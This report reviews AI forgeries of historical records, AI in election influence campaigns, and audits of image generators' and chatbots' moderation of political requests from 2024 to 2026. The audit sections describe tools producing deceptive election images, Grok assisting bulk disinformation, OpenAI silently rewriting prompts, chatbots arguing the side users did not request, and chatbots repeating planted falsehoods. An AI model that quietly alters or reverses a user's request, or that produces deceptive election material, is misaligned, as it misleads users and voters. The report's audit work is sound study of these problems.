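*P* = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00000001,

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways in which exactly *k* of the 64 bits can differ. That is one in 100 million, but a search through a billion images would still return about ten false matches. Newspaper pages resemble one another, so the real number would be higher. Worse, changing one name on a page hardly alters its pattern of light and dark. The forged court report would probably match the genuine page.

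A document missing from the archive may still be genuine. Suppose people cite 1,000 old documents, of which 100 are forgeries, and the archive holds 90% of the genuine ones. It would lack 190 of the documents, including 90 genuine ones. If it held only 60% of the genuine ones, 360 of the 460 missing documents would be genuine.

The archive's usefulness also depends on the kind of fraud. Shapiro and Mattmann mention photographs that Stalin's regime altered to remove people it had executed. A record of the originals would expose such changes. They also describe how Slovenia erased more than 18,000 people, mainly Roma and other non-Slovenes, from its residents' registry in 1992 and often destroyed their papers. A stored copy would have helped those people, but a hash alone would not, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

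The archive would have done little against the Zinoviev Letter. The letter was supposedly secret, so the archive would have had no original to compare it with. It would have held that day's *Daily Mail* and confirmed that the newspaper had printed the letter. *Holding the Line*, a paper from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, treats authentication, or confirming where content comes from, separately from verification. The proposed archive can authenticate a document without establishing that its contents are true.

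### The Global Authentic Memory Initiative

The Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a German non-profit, is building a system similar to the 2024 proposal for Holocaust records. Three students at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich founded it in November 2025, according to LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* (2026). Shapiro joined GAMI's academic advisory board in 2026.

GAMI computes an exact hash of each file and records it in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and nobody can practically rewrite. The archive or memorial site that holds the file also signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, even if GAMI has closed. The files never leave the institution, which avoids much of the copyright problem. In this design archives vouch for the documents, whereas Shapiro and Mattmann would have given AI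 companies a much larger role.

A time stamp from 2026 proves only that a file existed by then. It is convincing evidence against AI forgery only if AI could not yet have produced the file. Rosa Bauer, one of the founders, says that people can still reliably tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones but will lose that ability within a few years. They may already have lost it for still photographs. In such cases the proof depends mostly on the institution's signature and its records of how it acquired the material.

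GAMI plans to work with the German Federal Archives and with memorial sites including Dachau and Flossenbürg. In 2024 Shapiro and Mattmann asked who would pay for an archive and pointed to government and industry. Both are now funding GAMI on a small scale, with €300,000 from Google.org and €100,000 from the German government's culture commissioner, as Hesse (2026) reported in *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen*. Starling Lab, a separate project, is using a blockchain to preserve the USC Shoah Foundation's 56,000 recorded testimonies, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Starling Lab, a moonshot project*.

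Fake images of the camps are already common enough to study systematically. For *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026), an analyst collected 100 Facebook posts between June and August 2026, focusing on the Neuengamme camp in Hamburg. Summers, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, found spammers presenting AI-generated pictures as genuine photographs of survivors. The spammers appear more interested in clicks than in rewriting history. Many of their images show invented scenes, so no archive holds an original that would expose them as fake.

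Proof of authenticity also helps only if people see the authentic material. Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, observes that more high-quality information about the Holocaust exists than ever before, and that the difficulty is getting it to audiences. Some distortions don't involve a forger. The Art Newspaper (2024), covering a UNESCO report, noted that generative AI can invent historical narratives and sources by itself.

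### Watermarks and labels by 2026

Shapiro and Mattmann's prediction that people will distrust unmarked files applies to marks that certify authentic content. Other marks identify AI output, such as the watermark that Google's SynthID adds to images generated by Google's own models. If people come to rely on those marks, an unmarked photograph from 1931 will look more genuine.

The best-known standard of that type comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group led by technology companies. The standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to a photograph or video at the moment of capture. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that participants at a June event found it hard to use because it affects every step from creation to distribution and needs constant retesting. These difficulties suggest that provenance labels are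 not yet common enough for people to distrust a file that lacks one. Mass distrust of unmarked historical material is therefore still a prediction.

The same difficulties weaken the essay's optimism about current events, because fewer labels also mean less protection for new material. Badgi's *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (2026) describes governments struggling to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters.

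Experiments give the optimistic view some support. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 participants fakes that suggested a politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), a preregistered experiment, found that belief in false headlines was higher when the accompanying image looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. It also found preliminary evidence that paying attention to an image's properties could lower that belief. Corrections can therefore limit some of the harm if they reach the people who saw the fake.

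### Fabrication and selective exposure

Shapiro gives more weight to whether corrections reach those people in his second essay, *What happens when seeing is no longer believing?*, written with Vestal McIntyre for the December 2025 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The essay starts with the benefits of democracy, which include better health, stronger economies and peace. Shapiro and McIntyre attribute these to accountability and collective problem-solving, which depend on deliberation grounded in shared facts. They expect two trends to threaten that deliberation over the next decade. People increasingly consume content they already agree with (selective exposure), and technology can produce realistic audio, documents, photographs and video of events that never happened.

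The two trends plausibly reinforce each other. Fabricated evidence can seem to prove whatever a group already believes, and selective exposure can keep the correction from reaching that group. Shapiro and McIntyre also argue that people who cannot agree on the core facts of history have no basis for holding politicians responsible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quoted their warning, which they trace to George Orwell, that "terrible things follow when leaders can create their own facts".

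The second essay is more pessimistic about the present. In 2024 Shapiro expected societies to cope with fakes of current events and worried mainly about fakes of past events. By the end of 2025 he saw a threat to public debate in general. Both essays offer a remedy, but the emphasis moved from an archive to "age-old approaches grounded in reputation", supported by modern technology.

Reputation addresses a weakness of purely technical proof. The Tech Policy Press essay *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* points out that a blockchain certificate is useless to citizens who distrust the institution behind it. But selective exposure can also lead two political camps to trust different newspapers and universities, so that each has its own authorities to declare a video real or fake. A reputation-based system needs at least some institutions that both camps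 trust, and the trends described in the essay make those harder to maintain.

Selective exposure also limits how many people's views a fake can change. The Russian tweets of 2016 reached mainly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump. A forged video with a similar audience might change few votes but still leave two groups arguing from incompatible facts, a harm that studies measuring only votes would not detect.

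### AI in real campaigns

In actual campaigns, the clearest effect of AI has been on production. In *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted AI tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These findings do not show how many people the site reached or persuaded.

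Some operators now try to extend their reach through AI assistants. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm employed by Israel's government. The institute released more than 100 reports in just over a week, apparently so that search engines and chatbots would use them as sources. Orr Bueno's account comes from a newsletter and describes what the campaign intended better than what it achieved.

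A case from the 2026 US midterm elections shows that false claims can get into AI tools' answers. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. As in 1924, the accusation appeared shortly before the vote. This time, people could encounter it in an answer from a well-known company's product rather than from an anonymous account. The episode does not show how many people received or believed such an answer.

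Researchers at Clemson University have measured reach more directly by tracking fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with two of the researchers by writing that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A search shows that a story has attracted someone's attention, though that person may be looking for a fact-check. Still, this effect fits the concern about deliberation well, because voters who spend a week discussing an invented scandal have less time for real issues, even if most of them never believe it.

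Experiments show that AI can also change opinions under the right conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion among the 3,160 participants had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

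Together, these results suggest that AI is most persuasive when people engage directly with its arguments. Covert social media posts rarely get that kind of engagement, so they may not have similar effects. Both experiments also tested arguments made by AI, whereas Shapiro's essays are mainly about forged evidence. Dan's study of fake scandal videos is closer to his concern, and it found that fact-checking only partly repaired the damage the videos did.

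## Audits of how AI tools handle political requests, 2024 to 2026

How easily people can make political fakes depends partly on what AI companies let their tools produce. Content moderation is the rules and tools a company uses to decide what its users may post or generate. Since 2024 Shapiro and Kevin Greene, a research manager at ESOC, have studied the moderation of AI tools through audits. In an audit, outsiders send a system a fixed set of requests and record how it responds.

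### An audit built from headlines

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested three image generators over the last three months of the campaign and the month after it. Earlier audits had mostly used prompts that researchers wrote to probe for disinformation. For *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 40 prompts about the election, ran them on four generators, and obtained election disinformation in 41% of 160 tests.

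Hand-written prompts can show that a safeguard fails, but they reveal little about how a tool handles the wider range of requests people make. A single round of tests also cannot show whether a policy has changed. Greene and colleagues started from headlines because they wanted requests that people might plausibly make in response to the news.

The team collected headlines from 31 popular news sites, some reliable and some not, between May and July 2024. They then sampled 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, and four Democrats whom the press considered likely running mates for Harris (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). Three of these four appeared in too few headlines, so the team put their names into headlines about the Democratic presidential candidate. These altered headlines made up 54 of the 200, including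 all 25 for Walz.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turned each headline into a description beginning "A photograph" and then reworded it, which gave 400 prompts. Every week for 18 weeks, the team sent all 400 to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a less-studied service aimed at artists, for a total of 7,200 requests to each company. The team used the companies' APIs, which let software send requests directly to a model.

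Headlines are still a substitute for real requests. Few people would type a paragraph as polished as the ones GPT-4o wrote. The prompts also never changed, so by November they described news from the previous summer.

### Blocking and rewriting

OpenAI and Stability AI blocked similar shares of the requests, but this hides a large difference in what got through.

| Company | Requests blocked | Share of 7,200 | Requests reaching the image model with a politician's name (approximate) |
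|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,227 | 17.04% | 60 |
| Stability AI | 1,063 | 14.76% | 6,137 |
| StarryAI | 0 | 0% | 7,200 |

The last column reflects OpenAI's second method of moderation, which was to rewrite prompts automatically before passing them to DALL·E 3. Users could not turn this off. A request for Tim Walz campaigning across the country became a request for "a Caucasian male politician" doing the same. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did, mostly by using "Vance" as a first name. Greene and colleagues found no sign that the other two companies replaced names.

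The rewritten prompts stayed close to the originals by cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. The average never fell below 0.92. Removing a name changes this score only slightly, even though it greatly changes what the picture can be used for. The audit measured blocks and rewrites but did not check whether the finished pictures resembled anyone.

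Stability AI's overall rate of 14.76% is misleading in a different way. The company blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64%, 85 times the rate of the week before. In a set of 400 prompts, that is a rise from about three blocked prompts to about 255. The stricter moderation lasted until two weeks after the election. Four weeks at 64%, averaged over 18 weeks, come to

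4 × 64% / 18 ≈ 14%,

and scattered blocks in the other weeks account for the rest. No single week had a rate near 14%. An auditor who tested Stability AI in one randomly chosen week would have had a 14 in 18 chance of finding almost no moderation and a 4 in 18 chance of finding a lot.

During the strict period, Stability AI blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about the other politicians, which suggests a deliberate election safeguard. The company never announced it, according to Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*. Many Americans had already voted by late October.

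OpenAI's weekly blocking rate was steadier, generally between 15% and 20%, but the prompts it blocked changed from week to week. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, compared with 96% at Stability AI. Someone whose request OpenAI refused could often have succeeded by trying again, although the rewriting would usually have removed the name.

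Of the prompts that either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked in a given week, both blocked only about 10%. This is close to the roughly 9% expected if the two companies had decided independently at their overall rates, with both blocking about 2.5% of requests and at least one blocking about 29%. OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may account for some of the disagreement, because the two image models received different text.

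Only three prompts were blocked in every one of the 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked one about Harris staging a coup against Biden, which was based on a Newsmax headline. Stability AI blocked the other two, which both mentioned sex or sexual harassment. Stability AI allowed almost every other political prompt before late October, so those two probably triggered a filter for sexual content rather than one for politics.

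### Who makes the misleading images

The audit covers three companies and cannot show how many political fakes people made or saw. It also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported the work. Its support could hardly have affected the counts, because they come from the companies' own error messages, but the audit did not cover Microsoft's Image Creator, one of the four tools CCDH had tested.

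Greene and colleagues defend the focus on commercial tools by arguing that ordinary users, not influence campaigns, produce most misleading political content on social media, and that these users rarely have the skill or hardware to adapt an open-weight model. They cite two studies for the first claim. In one, Eady and colleagues analyzed Russian tweets from 2016 but did not count misleading posts by ordinary users. The other concerns Facebook in 2020. Both studies cover elections held before image generators were widely available, so neither can show who makes AI fakes.

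Politicians do not fit neatly into the division between ordinary users and covert campaigns. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January 2026 John Cornyn, a US senator from Texas, posted an AI-generated video that portrayed Representative Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" and did not disclose the use of AI. Even if politicians make few of the fakes, their large followings could give those fakes a big share of the views.

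The choice of tools is easier to defend than the claim about users. Politicians, their supporters and foreign operators can all use commercial generators, and Greene and colleagues note that Russian and Iranian campaigns had already used OpenAI's products. The more serious omission may be Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which gained an image generator during the audit. Michigan Public (2024) reported that August that other mainstream generators had stronger guardrails than Grok's; ChatGPT, for example, refused to depict someone stuffing a ballot drop box.

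### Image and video tools around the 2026 midterms

The 2024 results for these companies' products are out of date. OpenAI loosened its restrictions in 2025, when it released a new image model and let public figures opt out of appearing in its images. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), the Tow Center at Columbia University prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance and Harris. Google's Gemini, previously one of the most restrictive, had begun to allow realistic images of Trump and Biden. Sora, OpenAI's video app, generally required consent from the person shown.

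By the midterms, OpenAI had moved towards restricting images of particular scenes. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the vote, requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, now produce cartoons instead of realistic images. OpenAI also bans mass-produced campaign images and video for or against a candidate, and adds watermarks to its images. The document does not mention a general ban on depicting candidates.

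Other companies disclosed less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) found that Google's election page did not discuss safeguards against using its image and video generators to make deceptive content. Meta gave no information about safeguards for Meta AI, and xAI, which develops Grok, had no clear election policy.

Tests that summer found gaps in whatever safeguards existed. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, obtained some deceptive election images from every image tool it tried, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview by Hendrix (2026). Most chatbots stopped helping when the testers asked for material in bulk, but Grok did not. The chatbots often misidentified AI-generated images as real, including some that their own tools had made.

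These later tests cannot show whether moderation became looser or stricter overall. The Tow Center asked for protest scenes and the Brennan Center sought disinformation, whereas the 2024 audit used descriptions of everyday political news. OpenAI also announced its cartoon rule after the Brennan Center published its results. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss that rule, just as counting refusals missed the effect of rewriting in 2024.

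### Whether chatbots argue both sides

Greene and Shapiro applied a similar method to text in October 2025, testing whether a chatbot will argue either side of a contested issue on request. Their chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, appeared in a report led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025).

One audit sampled 50 headlines from 30 US news outlets in June 2025 and used language models to turn them into 264 opinion questions, such as whether Trump's tariffs could destabilise Europe's economy. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 were asked to write an answer arguing yes, an answer arguing no, and a social media post for each side, a total of 1,056 texts per model.

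The chapter distinguishes hard moderation, which is an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which changes what the user gets without refusing, for example by producing an argument for the opposite side. To measure soft moderation, the chapter uses GPT-4o to classify each text as arguing yes, arguing no or unclear.

No model refused any request. The table gives the percentage of texts that argued the opposite of what the prompt had asked for.

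| Model | Answer: yes | Answer: no | Post: yes | Post: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 22 |

GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human coders 89% of the time. The 11% error rate is about as high as the findings of 11% and 13%, but GPT-4o cannot have misread 11% of every model's texts, because Gemini and Grok scored as low as 2% or 3%. The mistakes probably cluster in ambiguous posts, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

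Results by topic are much less certain. GPT-4o reversed four of the five requested "no" posts about free speech, which Greene and Shapiro present as a notable restriction. Each of the 50 headlines produced about five questions, so all five free speech questions may come from one news story. Even if they were independent, a 95% interval for the reversal rate would run from about 28% to 99%. DeepSeek's reluctance to write that China was destabilising the Middle East fits earlier reports of censorship, but this finding is also based on few examples.

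Some reversals may have been misunderstandings. One question was whether suspending a professor for comments about Gaza would infringe academic freedom. A "negative" post should have argued that it would not, but GPT-4o wrote one attacking the suspension. It may have taken "negative" to mean critical. The instructions for posts also prohibited answering the question directly, so the posts lacked the clear "no" that established the position in the ordinary answers. Misunderstanding cannot explain every case, since DeepSeek defended public broadcasting funds when asked to argue against preserving them.

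Greene and Shapiro attribute much of the variation to companies' design choices, because they think large commercial models are probably trained on similar data. That is plausible but hard to check, because none of the eight AI providers covered by the wider report, The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, discloses its training datasets. Differences in how well models follow awkward instructions could also explain some of the variation. The chapter recommends testing other wordings and repeating each prompt, since a model can give different answers to the same request.

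### Deception and lawful speech

The image audit treats a tool that does whatever the user asks as a deception risk, but the chapter treats a tool that does anything else as restricting expression. Both standards can be reasonable, because a realistic photograph of an invented event can pass as evidence, whereas a post arguing against tariffs is ordinary political speech.

Political requests are hard for AI tools to handle because a request does not establish how someone will use the result. A fake photograph of a candidate can be satire in one setting and fraud in another. The same problem arises with text. The chapter's prompt, which asks for a short, confident, casual-sounding post that hides the question behind it, would also suit an operator running fake accounts. The Future of Free Speech suggests that models may be more cautious about posts than about abstract arguments because a user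 can circulate a post immediately.

The report ranks models by their willingness to engage with contentious views, measured against international human rights law, and gives Grok 4 a perfect score. The Brennan Center's testers found Grok the most willing to help with election disinformation. The two findings concern different requests, but they show why neither a low nor a high refusal rate is good in itself. Some of the reversals in the chapter are also easy to defend. All four models reversed some requests on LGBT topics, which included posts saying people should be ashamed of being bisexual. A company may reasonably decline to write that, even where the law permits it.

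Users who are refused know it and can go elsewhere, but those who get an argument for the side they didn't request, or a picture of an unnamed politician, may not realise that the company has intervened. Companies could disclose such interventions whether their rules are strict or permissive, and doing so would help users.

### Shapiro's case for continuing audits

Shapiro told Princeton SPIA that AI companies have "huge power" over what people can do with their tools, but no obligation to disclose their policies. He recommended ongoing public-interest audits of widely used systems, so that people can see how the tools work and what values their moderation reflects. Stability AI's unannounced change in October 2024 is the best evidence that such audits should be continuous.

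Other organisations already do part of this work for chatbots. The States United Democracy Center ran tests in 2025 and 2026 and collected nearly 1,000 responses from users in six swing states, according to CyberScoop. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined six models' answers about elections and compared their quality in English and Spanish.

Cost is less of an obstacle for a single study than for a permanent programme. Three researchers were able to run 21,600 image requests in 2024 because most of the work was automated. A permanent programme would also need staff to update the prompts, adapt to new products and check the automated scoring. Shapiro's grants for AI audits in 2025 were modest: $93,000 from Google and $40,000 from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab.

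Auditors that take money from the companies they test may be less independent. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers, refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Another proposal is for the industry to pay into a common pool, which would make auditors less dependent on any one company.

Auditors' access limits what they can learn, however well funded they are. Both of Shapiro's audits used APIs, and the apps that most people use may apply different rules. An outside test can also show that Stability AI began blocking candidates, but finding out why would require internal records or the company's cooperation. AVERI's Carly Tryens favours secure arrangements that would let auditors examine sensitive material without making it public. A dated public log of policy changes would be a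 much simpler start for image moderation.

Choosing a standard may be the hardest problem, because the standard can determine the result. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported an audit by Forum AI in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The Brennan Center found factual errors in about one in three answers, but the chatbots it tested also disputed every conspiracy theory the testers presented. The two audits found fairly similar rates of factual error, and their headlines differ mainly because the auditors counted different things as failure.

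Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing the prompts, the outputs and each component of a score, so that readers with other priorities can recalculate it. Greene and Shapiro have published the questions from their 2025 chapter. Someone would still have to choose which political issues to include, and a public body that made the choice could be accused of bias as easily as a company or a university.

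The newer grants could extend these audits to deliberate misuse. Google Research's *Google Academic Research Award Program recipients* lists Greene and Shapiro's project as "Methods for Systematic Audits of Risks from Malign Actors' Use of Generative AI", and the Microsoft grant is for "AI Risk Audits". Shapiro's July 2026 curriculum vitae does not identify any results from either grant.
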